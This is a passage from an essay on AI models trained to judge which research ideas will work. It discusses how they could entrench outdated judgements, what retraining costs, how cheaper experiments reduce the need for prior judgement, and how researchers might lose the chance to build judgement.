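If companies or journals start to rely on such models, the models could preserve the judgements of people who have left. Gong and colleagues write that scientific taste "was always being deposited in the institutional record". A model trained on that record can keep applying an editor's standards after the editor retires. Planck expected the opponents of a new idea to die eventually, but a model trained on their judgements could keep applying them indefinitely.

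Deep learning shows how a model trained on past papers could undervalue an approach that later succeeds. Machine-learning papers up to 2011 reported few wins for neural networks, so a model trained on them might have ranked the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest well below its rivals. Researchers could test this by training a model only on papers from before 2012. Wen and colleagues' newer pairs do not settle the question, because they come from a period when deep learning was already dominant.

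There is some evidence that a model's judgement becomes outdated. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021, and it reached only 53.7%. That model was also weaker, so its age may not be the reason. Retraining cost about $10 per field for one of the models that Gong and colleagues used, which makes a model easier to update than a professor who resists changing their views. But retraining needs new results, and if the old model has been choosing the experiments, there will be none for the ideas it rejected.

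Prior judgement may matter less, however, when experiments take less time. If each experiment in the opening example took 300 hours instead of 1,000, the team could run all three and would not need the colleague's advice. Kanke's experiments took at most 45 minutes each on one chip, and the agents completed 412 of the 415, so a poor ranking did little harm.

This works best for small experiments with a clear measure of success. A full training run for a frontier model will remain expensive, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. When experiments cost less, people also propose more of them. A team that can run three experiments but has 300 proposals still has to choose, and AI systems can produce proposals faster than anyone can test them.

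If experiments take less human work, people could also find it harder to acquire judgement. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory as a leader who supplies judgement and junior researchers who carry out the work. As AI takes over more of that work, the team can eventually shrink to the leader alone. If junior researchers learn judgement by running experiments, fewer of them will be ready to take over when the leader leaves. Fourie found no change in team sizes up to the end of 2025, but most researchers had barely begun to use AI agents by then.
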